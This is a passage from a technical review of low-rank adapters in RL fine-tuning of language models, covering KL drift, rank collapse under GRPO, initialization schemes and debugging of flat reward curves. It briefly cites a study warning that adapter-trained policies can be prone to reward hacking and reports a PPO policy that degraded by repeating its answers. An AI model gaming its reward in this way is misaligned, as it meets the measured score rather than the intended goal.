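Removing the penalty did not harm the win rate. With 805 instructions, differences of about a point mean little. PPO with full fine-tuning made the biographies longer and less accurate, while PPO with an adapter and no penalty made them nearly as long but reduced accuracy by only 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA acts as a regulariser because it leaves most of the model, including the feed-forward layers, unchanged.

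They admitted they hadn't properly tested this. They lacked the resources to run full fine-tuning, with or without the penalty, and said those experiments were critical to their hypothesis. The full fine-tuning row in the table is a checkpoint released by AlpacaFarm, the open-source project whose code they adapted. That checkpoint trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while their adapters trained for 100.

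Their own measurements also show that the adapter didn't keep the policy close to its starting point. By step 180, the KL without a penalty was about six times the KL with the standard one. Win rates were best when KL was between about 0.05 and 0.12 per token and dropped significantly at higher values, so a run without a penalty still had to stop before KL rose above that range. In one configuration, they deliberately trained the policy to move away from the reference. With the same small adapter, KL rose past 0.16 per token, where the learned reward stopped rising or began to fall.

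The explanation about frozen layers may not carry over to current practice either, since Schulman advises putting adapters on the feed-forward layers too. Setting alpha to 1 instead of 64 lowered the win rate by about 6 points, more than half of PPO's gain over the supervised checkpoint. With Adam, lowering alpha works much like lowering the learning rate, so the adapter with the low alpha probably stayed closer to the supervised model because it had learned less.

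### A bound on drift

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control, but with GRPO and a verifiable reward instead of PPO and a learned reward. It also attempts to explain the effect mathematically.

Their theorem concerns a network with a single layer, whose output is σ(W₀x + BAx) and which learns to classify inputs by plain gradient descent. The proof limits how far the updates can push the layer's output and converts that into a limit on KL. Leaving aside terms of the order of the squared learning rate,

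KL ≤ μ·exp(μ), where μ = √(rk) · ( ‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖ ).

Here k is the number of inputs, A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix M can stretch a vector.

The proof works without the factor √r, which Rottman and colleagues treat as the key insight because it tightens the bound at low rank. The factor appears because they replace ‖M‖ with a looser measure, the square root of the sum of M's squared entries, which can be up to √r times as large for a matrix of rank r. They could have used ‖M‖ itself, since by definition M can't stretch a vector by more than a factor of ‖M‖.

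Rank still enters through the size of the starting matrices. In the final form of the bound, μ becomes

C(2√r + √d + √k)²,

where d is the number of outputs and C grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises the squared term by only 30%, while doubling the learning rate more than doubles C. So even on its own terms, the formula makes the learning rate at least as important as the rank.

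The setting also differs from ordinary LoRA training. The theorem assumes that A and B both start with random values, whereas B normally starts at zero, and it leaves out the α/r factor and Adam. Rottman and colleagues present the result as intuition, not as a prediction for real models. An upper bound also can't show that one policy drifts further than another, because a policy with a loose bound may still stay close to its reference.

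### Three hundred steps of GRPO

Rottman and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K for 300 steps, with adapters on every linear layer. They ran each model at six ranks from 4 to 128, both without a KL penalty and with one (β = 0.05).

KL grew with rank in all three models. It stayed low at ranks up to 16 and was roughly ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above. Removing the KL penalty barely affected accuracy. Averaged over the six ranks, GSM8K scores changed by −0.04 points for Qwen, +0.20 for Llama and +1.49 for Gemma.

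The Gemma experiments added the comparison that Sun and colleagues had lacked. With full fine-tuning, the reward fell to zero without a penalty and ended at 3.0 with one. The rank-16 adapter's reward ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty, and its KL stayed at about a tenth of the full fine-tuning value throughout. The penalty lowered KL only modestly for either method. This is the best evidence from reinforcement learning for the view, because the adapter earned more reward while drifting less.

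It is also a single comparison on one small model with one random seed, so an unlucky run could explain the collapse. Adapters also do not always prevent collapse. *Structure Over Scale* reports that high-rank adapters collapsed abruptly under GRPO, again with a verifiable reward.

### One learning rate for two methods

Rottman and colleagues report only one learning rate, 0.000005, so they presumably used it for both the adapter and full fine-tuning. That undermines the comparison. If the best rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, a shared rate has to be too low for the adapter, too high for full fine-tuning, or both.

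The shared learning rate seems more likely to have been too high for full fine-tuning than too low for the adapter. In its replication of Schulman's work, Hugging Face used 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for the adapter. The shared rate, 0.000005, is five times the first and half the second. A full fine-tuning run at five times a sensible rate might well collapse without a penalty, whether or not low rank limits drift. If the rate had instead suited full fine-tuning, the adapter would have run at about a tenth of its best rate and might have drifted less because it trained more slowly. But its reward was higher than full fine-tuning's, so it can't have been badly undertrained.

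Explaining the gap in KL doesn't require a special effect of rank either. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change in the policy's log-probabilities, so ten times the KL means full fine-tuning moved them only about three times as far (√10 is about 3.2). A mismatch in learning rates could easily produce a difference that size.

Supervised experiments show how much the choice of learning rate can matter. When *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German, full fine-tuning followed the same curve as an adapter with a learning rate about eight times higher. The best rates for the two methods may differ by even more. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a ratio of about 33 between them in two model families. Learning rates also affect comparisons between LoRA variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten methods and concluded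 that badly chosen rates had created a false impression of progress over ordinary LoRA.

The trend across ranks has a similar weakness, because Rottman and colleagues don't state how they set alpha. Under Adam, a fixed alpha makes the first updates equally large at every rank, but many people raise alpha with rank to keep α/r constant. The initial change then grows in proportion to rank, so rank 128 starts with updates up to 32 times as large as those at rank 4. Since KL grows with the square of the change, this would be far more than enough to produce the reported trend.

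If Rottman and colleagues did keep alpha fixed, the growth of KL with rank would be harder to dismiss. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), which introduced rsLoRA, found in supervised experiments that changing the rank under the usual α/r scaling had little effect on the loss.

In the Gemma runs without a penalty, GSM8K accuracy rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. The adapters that drifted further also seem to have learned more, as they would if their effective learning rate was higher. But the pattern could be noise, since there was only one seed, and it doesn't appear in the runs with a penalty.

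### Forgetting at matched performance

A fair test would give each method its own range of learning rates and compare drift between policies that earn the same reward. None of these reinforcement learning studies does that. Researchers have come closer in supervised training, where they measure forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Forgetting differs from KL from a reference, but if the view is right, adapters should reduce both.

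*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so some of its advantage may come from learning less.

*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) reports the extreme case in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA preserved almost all of the model's earlier abilities, so the run would look successful if judged only on retention. But the model had barely learned the new task, with an average accuracy of 19%.

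*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later study of the same model, gives the view much stronger support. It tried four learning rates per method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data. On satellite images, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41.2% of the model's earlier accuracy on everyday objects. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Full fine-tuning kept more at a lower learning rate, but no more than 55.0% at any of the four rates. LoRA's two-point lower accuracy on satellite images can't plausibly explain why it kept so much more.

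In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on mathematics, instructions and code, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics. For each method, they tried a grid of learning rates and plotted how much each checkpoint saved during training had learned against how much it had forgotten.

In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were similar. Higher ranks also tended to give a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower ones, the opposite of what the view predicts. But the result depends on the optimiser, since full fine-tuning did best with the one used in pretraining.

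Liu and colleagues also reproduced the familiar finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when they compared the methods only at the learning rate at which each learned most. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning can also make it learn less and forget less.

It isn't clear why CLIP behaves differently. The CLIP study tried fewer learning rates, and results from a model that classifies images may not apply to one that writes text. Liu and colleagues' result seems more relevant to language models, but nobody has repeated their experiment with reinforcement learning.

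An adapter can still forget a lot. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA had lost about 5.5 points on earlier tasks at the point where it had learned the most from MATH. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods and found that LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. It forgot the most in one of the other three, where the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate.

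### Learned rewards

There is less evidence from RLHF itself, and it is older. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a Google study, found adapters comparable to full fine-tuning, but it can't test this view because it doesn't report how far the policies drifted. It used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, and kept a KL penalty throughout.

The study does show the difference in learning rates for reward models, where the best rate for adapters was 20 times that for full fine-tuning on harmlessness data and 10 times on Reddit summaries. It lists only one rate for the reinforcement learning stage on Reddit summaries. The lowest rank also did worse on one task, operating a phone's interface. The rank-1 policy scored 77.7%, the same as the supervised model, while rank 16 reached 86.4%. The study warns that adapter methods can be prone to overfitting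 and reward hacking, and does not treat them as a safeguard.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) give a clearer counterexample in *Efficient RLHF*. They ran PPO on Llama 7B with rank-128 adapters on all linear layers, a learned reward and a KL penalty (β = 0.02). Like Sun and colleagues, they lacked the resources for PPO with full fine-tuning. On Stack Exchange questions, the policy learned to repeat its answers, and several attempts to prevent this failed. GPT-4 rated the supervised model's answers better 46.4% of the time and the PPO policy's answers better 42.0% of the time. So the adapters and the penalty together didn't stop the policy from getting worse, although the rank was much higher than the 8 that Sun and colleagues used.

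Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, provide the most direct test of whether a model keeps its earlier abilities when trained on a learned reward. In their main experiments, they trained OpenLLaMA-3B by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on it as an ordinary example. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse. LoRA reduced this decline but also lowered the reward.

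Lin and colleagues found a better trade-off by averaging the model's weights from before and after training, which needs no adapter. This agrees with the supervised results of Liu and colleagues. Low rank is one of several ways to keep a model near its starting point, and it isn't obviously the most efficient.

Recent PPO runs with adapters have kept the KL penalty. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained policies of up to 410 million parameters against a learned reward, with ranks from 8 to 32, and adjusted β during training to target a KL of 6.0. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) used rank 16 with a starting β of 0.5, ten times TRL's default.

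With a learned reward, keeping the penalty is sensible because it adds little time to a run with an adapter. In Rottman and colleagues' experiments, dropping it saved an average of 7 to 20 minutes per run, or 5 to 11% of the running time.

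## The view that adapters add failures of their own

An adapter trains the product of two matrices, and a product responds to gradients differently from a single matrix. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix W, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by −ηG in full fine-tuning. With an adapter scaled by s = α/r, the same step changes the weights by approximately

−ηs²( G·AᵀA + B·BᵀG ).

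The current A and B therefore filter the gradient, so steps are larger in directions where A and B are already large and zero in directions absent from both. A direction that starts larger can outgrow the others even if the gradient is equally strong in all of them, which doesn't happen in full fine-tuning.

Schulman, whose results mostly favour adapters, attributes their extra loss with large batches in supervised training to the product BA. A stronger version of this view is that the product can make a reinforcement learning run fail outright where full fine-tuning would succeed. The evidence for the stronger version comes from adapters with very high ranks and adapters with unusual starting values, all trained on verifiable rewards.

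### Failure at high rank

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the Qwen 3 8B base model with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the policy had to learn the answer format as well as the mathematics. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.75 for good formatting, and used no KL penalty. Every adapter had an alpha of 32 and a learning rate that rose to 0.00001 over the first tenth of training, then fell along a cosine curve to 15% of that peak. Each update used 64 responses, eight for each of eight problems, so one pass through the data took 674 updates.

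| Rank | Accuracy | Effective rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 18.0 |

Kazakov and Javat call the drop between ranks 64 and 128 "rank collapse". The drop can't be due to a lack of capacity, because the larger adapters have more of it. An excess of trainable weights can't explain it either, because full fine-tuning trained about twelve times as many weights as the rank-256 adapter and reached 77.3%. The comparison with full fine-tuning is the best evidence that the adapter itself caused the drop.

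Small batches give noisy gradients, so Kazakov and Javat tried larger ones. They kept to one pass through the data, which meant fewer updates.

| Adapter | 64 responses, 674 updates | 128 responses, 337 updates | 256 responses, 168 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
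| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

The high ranks still failed with larger batches, and rank 64 now failed too. A second random seed gave almost the same results for rank 64 (73.8%, 8.6% and 4.2%), and rank 256 was again near zero. Since rank 64 works at one batch size and fails at another, a simple software limit on rank probably isn't the cause. The second seed covered only ranks 8, 64 and 256, so the 4.7% at rank 128 comes from a single run.

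Sampling more responses per problem, which should give GRPO more groups that contain both right and wrong answers, didn't help much either. Going from 4 to 16 responses raised accuracy from 2.3% to 6.6% at rank 256 and from 75.0% to 78.7% at rank 8.

### Collapse or failure to start

In the training curves for batches of 256, rank 8 improved steadily, while ranks 64 and above stayed near zero from beginning to end. Kazakov and Javat conclude that these higher-rank runs failed to start learning and weren't just slow. The term "collapse" can mislead here because it suggests a policy that learns and then gets worse.

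After only 168 updates, it is hard to tell whether a run will never learn or just hasn't started learning yet. Base models that earn almost no reward at first can go many updates without improving before they start to learn. Rank 64 might have begun to learn if the run with batches of 128 had continued past update 337.

A late start is a less convincing explanation for rank 256. Accuracy reached only 6.6% in the group-size test with 16 responses per problem, even though that run would have had about 1,350 updates if it also used 64 responses per update and one pass through the data.

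Kazakov and Javat also report that reward collapsed when they trained a QuanTA adapter on the MATH problems at a constant learning rate. Reward rose until about update 200 and was close to zero by update 280. They attribute the collapse to the optimiser still taking large steps late in training, when the advantage estimates had become unreliable. Adding the warm-up and cosine decay prevented it.

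They write that constant learning rates made every method collapse at a batch size of 64, but they show only the QuanTA run. Yin and colleagues and Schulman both trained ordinary LoRA at constant rates without a collapse. Learning-rate decay is an easy precaution for small batches, but this one run doesn't show that adapters need it more than full fine-tuning does.

### Effective rank

The last column of the rank table measures how many directions an update actually uses. Take the singular values of the weight change, square them, and divide by their total to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The effective rank is

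exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

An update spread evenly over four directions has an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

At rank 256, the update had an effective rank of only 18, or 7% of the available rank. Kazakov and Javat see this concentration as a sign of what goes wrong at high rank, and we would expect roughly this from the filtered gradient. But concentration can't be enough to cause failure, because the rank-1 adapter put its whole update in one direction and tied for the best LoRA score. The failed rank-256 update was also more spread out than the successful one at rank 64. Kazakov and Javat accept that no threshold in effective rank separates good runs from bad ones.

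The measurement also comes after training, so the shape of the update may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. A policy that earned almost no reward had little but noise to learn from. The clearest finding is that most of the extra rank went unused, which fits Schulman's view that reinforcement learning needs very little rank.

### DoRA and QuanTA

DoRA computes each layer with

W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖,

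where the norm is taken column by column and m is a trainable list of column lengths that starts at the lengths in W. If BA makes a column longer, the division shrinks it again, so BA can only turn the column. Changes in length have to come from m.

QuanTA, short for Quantum-Informed Tensor Adaptation, borrows a structure from many-body physics. It treats a dimension of 4,096 as a 16 by 16 by 16 grid and builds the weight change from a chain of small trainable tensors, one for each axis. The weight change can have full rank even though the version in the table trains only 35.3 million parameters, fewer than a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

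Kazakov and Javat think both methods help because their structure limits which weight changes training can reach while spreading the update over many directions. They found much higher effective ranks for both than for LoRA, but say they haven't established the cause. Part of DoRA's higher rank may follow directly from its formula, because rescaling the columns of W is itself a high-rank change, whatever the rank of BA.

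The evidence that DoRA avoids rank collapse is weak. Its accuracy was 81.9% at rank 8, 84.0% at rank 16, 80.9% at rank 32 and 75.0% at rank 64, the highest rank tested. LoRA also declined gently up to rank 64 at this batch size, so these runs don't show whether DoRA would collapse at rank 128. With batches of 256, DoRA's accuracy fell to 22.5%, barely above LoRA's at rank 8.

QuanTA did much better with large batches. Its structure could be the reason, but the same learning rate produces steps of a different size in a different parameterisation, so QuanTA may have been learning faster.

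Both scores of 84.0% came from one seed. Over three seeds, QuanTA averaged 75.1%, DoRA 74.4% and full fine-tuning 73.2%, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points. On Skywork-Hard, another set of difficult mathematics problems, the three-seed averages were 18.5% for QuanTA and 17.9% for LoRA. The gap was larger on logic puzzles, where QuanTA scored 20.6% and LoRA 11.8%, again with one seed. QuanTA also failed in one run when Kazakov and Javat trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. A smaller QuanTA adapter ended at 0.8% on one of three seeds, while LoRA stayed between 27% and 35% on all three.

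### Why Schulman saw no collapse

Schulman trained the same base model on the same family of problems and got nearly identical learning curves at every rank. Kazakov and Javat note that his result covers rank 128.

| | *Structure Over Scale* | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The 5,399 hardest in DeepMath | DeepMath, about 103,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 at every rank | Best of a sweep at each rank |
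| Schedule | Warm-up, then cosine decay | Constant |
| Reward | Correct answer plus formatting | Correct answer |

Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to a combination of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Their own results make it unlikely that either batch size or schedule alone explains it. They describe Schulman's batches as large, but larger batches made Kazakov and Javat's runs worse. They also found a constant learning rate more dangerous than a decaying one, and Schulman used a constant rate. The remaining possible explanations are the number of updates, the difficulty of the problems and the learning rate itself.

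The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference between ranks, even though they didn't retune it for each one. A badly chosen rate should have hurt rank 8 almost as much as rank 256, because they used the α/r scaling, under which Chen and colleagues found that the best rate hardly changes with rank. In Schulman's supervised runs, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

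Two findings from supervised training are reasons not to dismiss it. Chen and colleagues found that the range of workable learning rates is narrow under this scaling, and that training can diverge slightly above the best rate. They also found that the best rate rises a little with rank, so a rate near the bottom of the workable range could be just high enough at rank 32 and too low at rank 256. This would fit runs that never start learning, though a shift of less than a factor of two seems small for a fall from 73% to 5%.

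Adam's small constant ε may also matter. With α/r scaling, the gradient for each entry of B is 32 times smaller at rank 256 than at rank 8. Adam normally cancels this difference, but it also adds ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Schulman sets ε to zero when arguing that training dynamics don't change with these scales. If the gradients are small enough, ε will shrink the updates at high rank. Larger batches average out noise and make the gradients even smaller, so ε could also explain why rank 64 failed with larger batches. This is only a guess, but logging the size of BA during training would test it.

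Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the interaction between A and B is the cause. Chen and colleagues show that when A starts random and B starts at zero, changes to A matter less as rank grows. A high-rank adapter therefore learns mainly through B, almost as if A were frozen. Problems caused by training both matrices at once should then shrink as rank grows, not appear suddenly at rank 128.

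Other experiments at high rank give mixed results. Rottman and colleagues trained three smaller models at rank 128 without a collapse. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, used GRPO with a verifiable mathematics reward to train five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, each for at most 24 hours on one graphics card. Training at rank 256 produced higher rewards than at ranks 8 and 64 on general instruction-tuned models and on DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, however, accuracy collapsed at rank 256 and was mostly unchanged at the lower ranks.

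Khan and colleagues suggest that noisy updates damage models already highly tuned for mathematics. The size of the updates could explain the same pattern. Their paper gives the adapter as W + BA, without a factor that shrinks as rank grows. If their code worked the same way and used Adam with the same learning rate at every rank, the first change in a layer's output was about 32 times larger at rank 256 than at rank 8. Small updates would barely change any of the models, while large ones would improve some and badly damage others.

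A learning-rate sweep at each rank would settle most of this. The sweep could cover ranks 8, 64, 128 and 256 at five rates each, from 0.000003 to 0.0003, with the batch size and number of updates fixed. A LoRA run in *Structure Over Scale* took about 13 hours on four H100s, so the 20 runs would need roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per seed. If rank 256 reached the high 70s at any rate, rank collapse would be a tuning problem. If it failed at every rate while full fine-tuning worked, the adapter would be the cause. Runs with A frozen would show whether training both matrices matters, and DoRA runs at ranks 128 and 256 would test whether its structure prevents the collapse.

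### Starting from singular vectors

The case against adapters is stronger when A and B start from the model's own weights. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, a sum of directions ordered by how strongly W stretches its inputs along them. PiSSA takes the r strongest directions and starts with

B₀ = UᵣΣᵣ^(1/2) and A₀ = Σᵣ^(1/2)Vᵣᵀ.

It then freezes the remainder, W − B₀A₀, and trains B and A. MiLoRA does the same with the r weakest directions. Both initially produce exactly the same output as the original model, and both have improved on ordinary LoRA in supervised training.

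They failed badly in reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues tested them on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as did Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. Both groups used DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, with a verifiable mathematics reward. Their averages cover different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

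| Starting values | Yin and colleagues, constant rate | Zhang and colleagues, cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 42.5% | 62.4% |
| MiLoRA | 18.0% | 51.7% |
| PiSSA | 0.2% | 4.6% |

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the learning rate, the choice of directions, and the scaling by singular values as possible causes. With a constant learning rate, reward collapsed under both PiSSA and MiLoRA, gradient norms were larger than with ordinary LoRA, and the policy moved further at each update. Cosine decay brought MiLoRA's training curve close to that of ordinary LoRA, but its final score was still almost 11 points lower. PiSSA collapsed late in training even with decay.

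To isolate the scaling, they used OLoRA, which they define as starting from the same directions as PiSSA but without the singular values (B₀ = Uᵣ and A₀ = Vᵣᵀ). OLoRA's reward fell later and less severely. Scaling matters because, in the filter formula at the start of this section, PiSSA's AᵀA and BBᵀ terms contain the singular values themselves. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove that under plain gradient descent, PiSSA's first update is at least σᵣ times as large as OLoRA's, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value PiSSA keeps. They trained with a version of Adam, which fixes how far each entry of A and B moves, so the factor should be closer to the square root of the singular values, which is still a much larger step for the strongest directions.

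PiSSA also lacks the gradual start that ordinary LoRA gets from setting B to zero. Both of its matrices start large, so changes to either affect the output immediately.

This explanation fits MiLoRA less well. Zhang and colleagues report an average starting norm of 5.11 for its rank-16 product, or singular values of about 1.3. Multiplying by 1.3 can't increase the updates much, yet removing the scaling made training about as stable as with ordinary LoRA. Yin and colleagues proposed instead that MiLoRA starts so close to zero that the gradient pulls it towards the strongest directions. Zhang and colleagues object that 5.11 isn't close to zero, and that ordinary LoRA starts at exactly zero and trains well.

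The two groups also disagree about where MiLoRA's update ends up. Yin and colleagues found a spike in the strongest directions, while Zhang and colleagues found the update concentrated in the weakest. But Zhang and colleagues measured the final BA, which includes the starting value B₀A₀, so some of that concentration was there before training began. Measuring BA − B₀A₀ would show what the policy learned. Nobody yet has a convincing explanation for why MiLoRA fails.

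The strongest directions aren't harmful in themselves. When Zhang and colleagues initialized A with them, unscaled, and set B to zero, the average score was 65.0%, against 62.4% for ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA's standard deviation was 3.0 points, so the result is better evidence that the method is safe than that it improves on LoRA. PiSSA's failure was less complete in a larger model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for 150 updates with a small KL penalty, PiSSA averaged 24.7% and ordinary LoRA 30.4%. PiSSA's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 44 points, so training probably collapsed on some seeds and not on others.

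These starting values also cause a problem in runs with a KL penalty, unless the trainer keeps a separate reference model. Switching off an ordinary adapter recovers the reference model, but switching off a PiSSA adapter leaves the weights W − B₀A₀, which lack the largest singular components of W. The penalty would then measure distance from this damaged model instead of the original.

### Other adapter types

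Apart from PiSSA and MiLoRA, most of the methods that Yin and colleagues compared scored between the untrained model's 40.5% and full fine-tuning's 44.9%.

| Method | What differs from ordinary LoRA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | Distributes rank between matrices during training | 44.2% |
| LoRA+ | Higher learning rate for B than for A | 43.9% |
| MiSS | Expands one small trained matrix across the layer | 43.4% |
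| LoRA-FA | Freezes A and trains only B | 43.0% |
| rsLoRA | Scales by α/√r | 42.3% |
| LayerNorm tuning | Trains only the normalisation layers | 41.8% |
| VeRA | Freezes random A and B, trains scaling vectors | 40.7% |
| IA³ | Trains only vectors that rescale activations | 22.3% |

The results in Yin and colleagues' paper don't justify its advice to stop using ordinary LoRA for this kind of training. The shared learning rate was probably too low for ordinary LoRA, and three of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The rsLoRA results are also identical to a set of ordinary LoRA results in the paper's learning-rate test, so one of them is probably a copying error.

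LoRA-FA did as well as ordinary LoRA without training A, as the theory of Chen and colleagues would predict. IA³'s score fell from 40.5% to 22.3%, which means that training damaged the model. Yin and colleagues attribute this to having too few parameters, but that should have left the score near 40.5%, and an unsuitable learning rate is a simpler explanation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA+ scored highest, but only 0.7 points above ordinary LoRA.

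### Settings for a new run

For a new run, the safest choice is the default initialization, with A random and B zero. PiSSA and MiLoRA are best kept for supervised training. A rank of 16 or 32 with α/r scaling is a reasonable starting point, and if the reward stays flat, a higher learning rate is worth trying before a higher rank. Runs that need rank 128 or more should have a short learning-rate sweep at that rank instead of reusing the rate from a smaller adapter.

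Warm-up and cosine decay require no extra compute and may prevent a late collapse when batches are as small as 64 responses. Keeping the number of updates the same is important when increasing the batch size, since even rank 8 fell to 20.3% when a larger batch left only 168 updates. DoRA is worth trying if time allows. At rank 16 in *Structure Over Scale*, it took 15.6 hours, compared with 12.4 for LoRA.

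These recommendations may not all carry over to RLHF, because none of the experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model usually gives different scores to different responses, so a policy is less likely to get stuck at the start with no signal. For example, the rank-128 adapter that Santacroce and colleagues trained on a learned reward did change the policy, though for the worse. PiSSA would probably still be risky, since its oversized updates come from the starting matrices, not the reward.

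## Reward that stops rising or never starts

A reward curve can be flat for several reasons. Training may not be changing the model, or it may be improving a copy that nobody samples from or tests. The updates may be too small, or the rewards may contain nothing to learn from. The policy may also have reached the limit of its adapter or base model. Raising the adapter's rank helps only when the adapter is the limit, so it makes sense to rule out the other causes first.

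### A loss near zero is normal

A logged loss of zero, which sometimes leads GRPO users to suspect a stalled run, is normal with one update per batch, because the advantages in each group cancel in the loss but not in its gradient. One update per batch is the default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the user was training a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices. The logged loss was 0.0 at every step, probably because the tiny KL term rounded to zero at four decimal places. One reply suggested four updates per batch. That would probably give a non-zero loss, because the ratios differ from 1 after the first update, but a non-zero loss isn't evidence of better learning. Von Csefalvay points out in *The post-training instrument cluster* that the GRPO loss can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run.

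The gradient norm is a better guide, but it isn't conclusive either. Once the policy has moved away from the reference, a KL penalty term produces a gradient even if every advantage is zero.

### Training that changes nothing

*PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, compares a 7-billion-parameter question-answering model trained with PPO to its supervised checkpoint. Every quality score was identical to the last digit: 0.0428571 for exact matches and, for word overlap, 0.657684 on ROUGE-1 and 0.418482 on BLEU. Only the running time differed, although the rewards had varied during training and the code had raised no errors.

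The script made only ten updates, each on one prompt, so a large improvement was unlikely. But even a slightly different model would normally change a word somewhere in its answers, which would change the later digits of the evaluation score. The two sets of answers were almost certainly identical, which suggests that the evaluation ran the same weights twice. The rewards varied during training, but each step used a different prompt, so the variation doesn't show that the model changed.

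The script defines an output folder called "ppo_model_final" but saves the trained model to "ppo_fine_tuned_model", so one possible explanation is that the evaluation looked in the first folder and missed the new weights. Someone who replied in the thread suspected frozen layers instead. Nobody confirmed either cause.

A user can easily freeze an adapter by accident. Hugging Face's PEFT library loads a saved adapter frozen unless the user turns on the "is_trainable" option, because the default is intended for inference. An adapter added to a model that already has one also stays inactive until the user selects it.

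A frozen adapter causes an error if nothing else is trainable, but otherwise training can continue without one. In *Retraining a peft model after loading*, training stopped immediately with a message that nothing required a gradient. In *Missing trainable parameters in a loaded LoRA model*, a supervised example, a RoBERTa classifier had about 300,000 fewer trainable parameters after being loaded from disk. A rank-8 adapter on two 768 by 768 matrices in each of 12 layers has 294,912 parameters, so the whole adapter was frozen. No error appeared because the classifier's output layer could still train. PPO carries the same risk because the value model can keep learning while the policy stays unchanged.

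According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the standard trainer reloads each adapter in its correct trainable state when a run is resumed, but custom loading code may not. The user in *PPOTrainer + LoRA and Continued Training* reloaded a PPO checkpoint by hand and saw the KL restart at zero. A resumed policy should begin with roughly the KL it had when training stopped. A restart at zero means either that the policy is missing the trained adapter, in which case the reward drops back to its original level, or that the reference has loaded the adapter too, in which case the reward continues where it left off.

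A few checks take minutes:

- The number of trainable parameters should equal the sum of (m + n)r over the adapted matrices, plus any value head.
- In a new adapter, B should no longer be zero after the first update with a non-zero learning rate.
- A fixed prompt should give different token probabilities with the adapter on and off.
- Multiplying B by 20 in a copy of the saved file should ruin the evaluation scores. If they don't change, the evaluation is ignoring the adapter.

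### An adapter that never reaches the sampler

Many runs generate text with a separate engine such as vLLM, which is much faster than the training code but has its own copy of the weights. According to Hugging Face, the generation server in TRL only generates text, and the trainer has to send it the new weights after each update.

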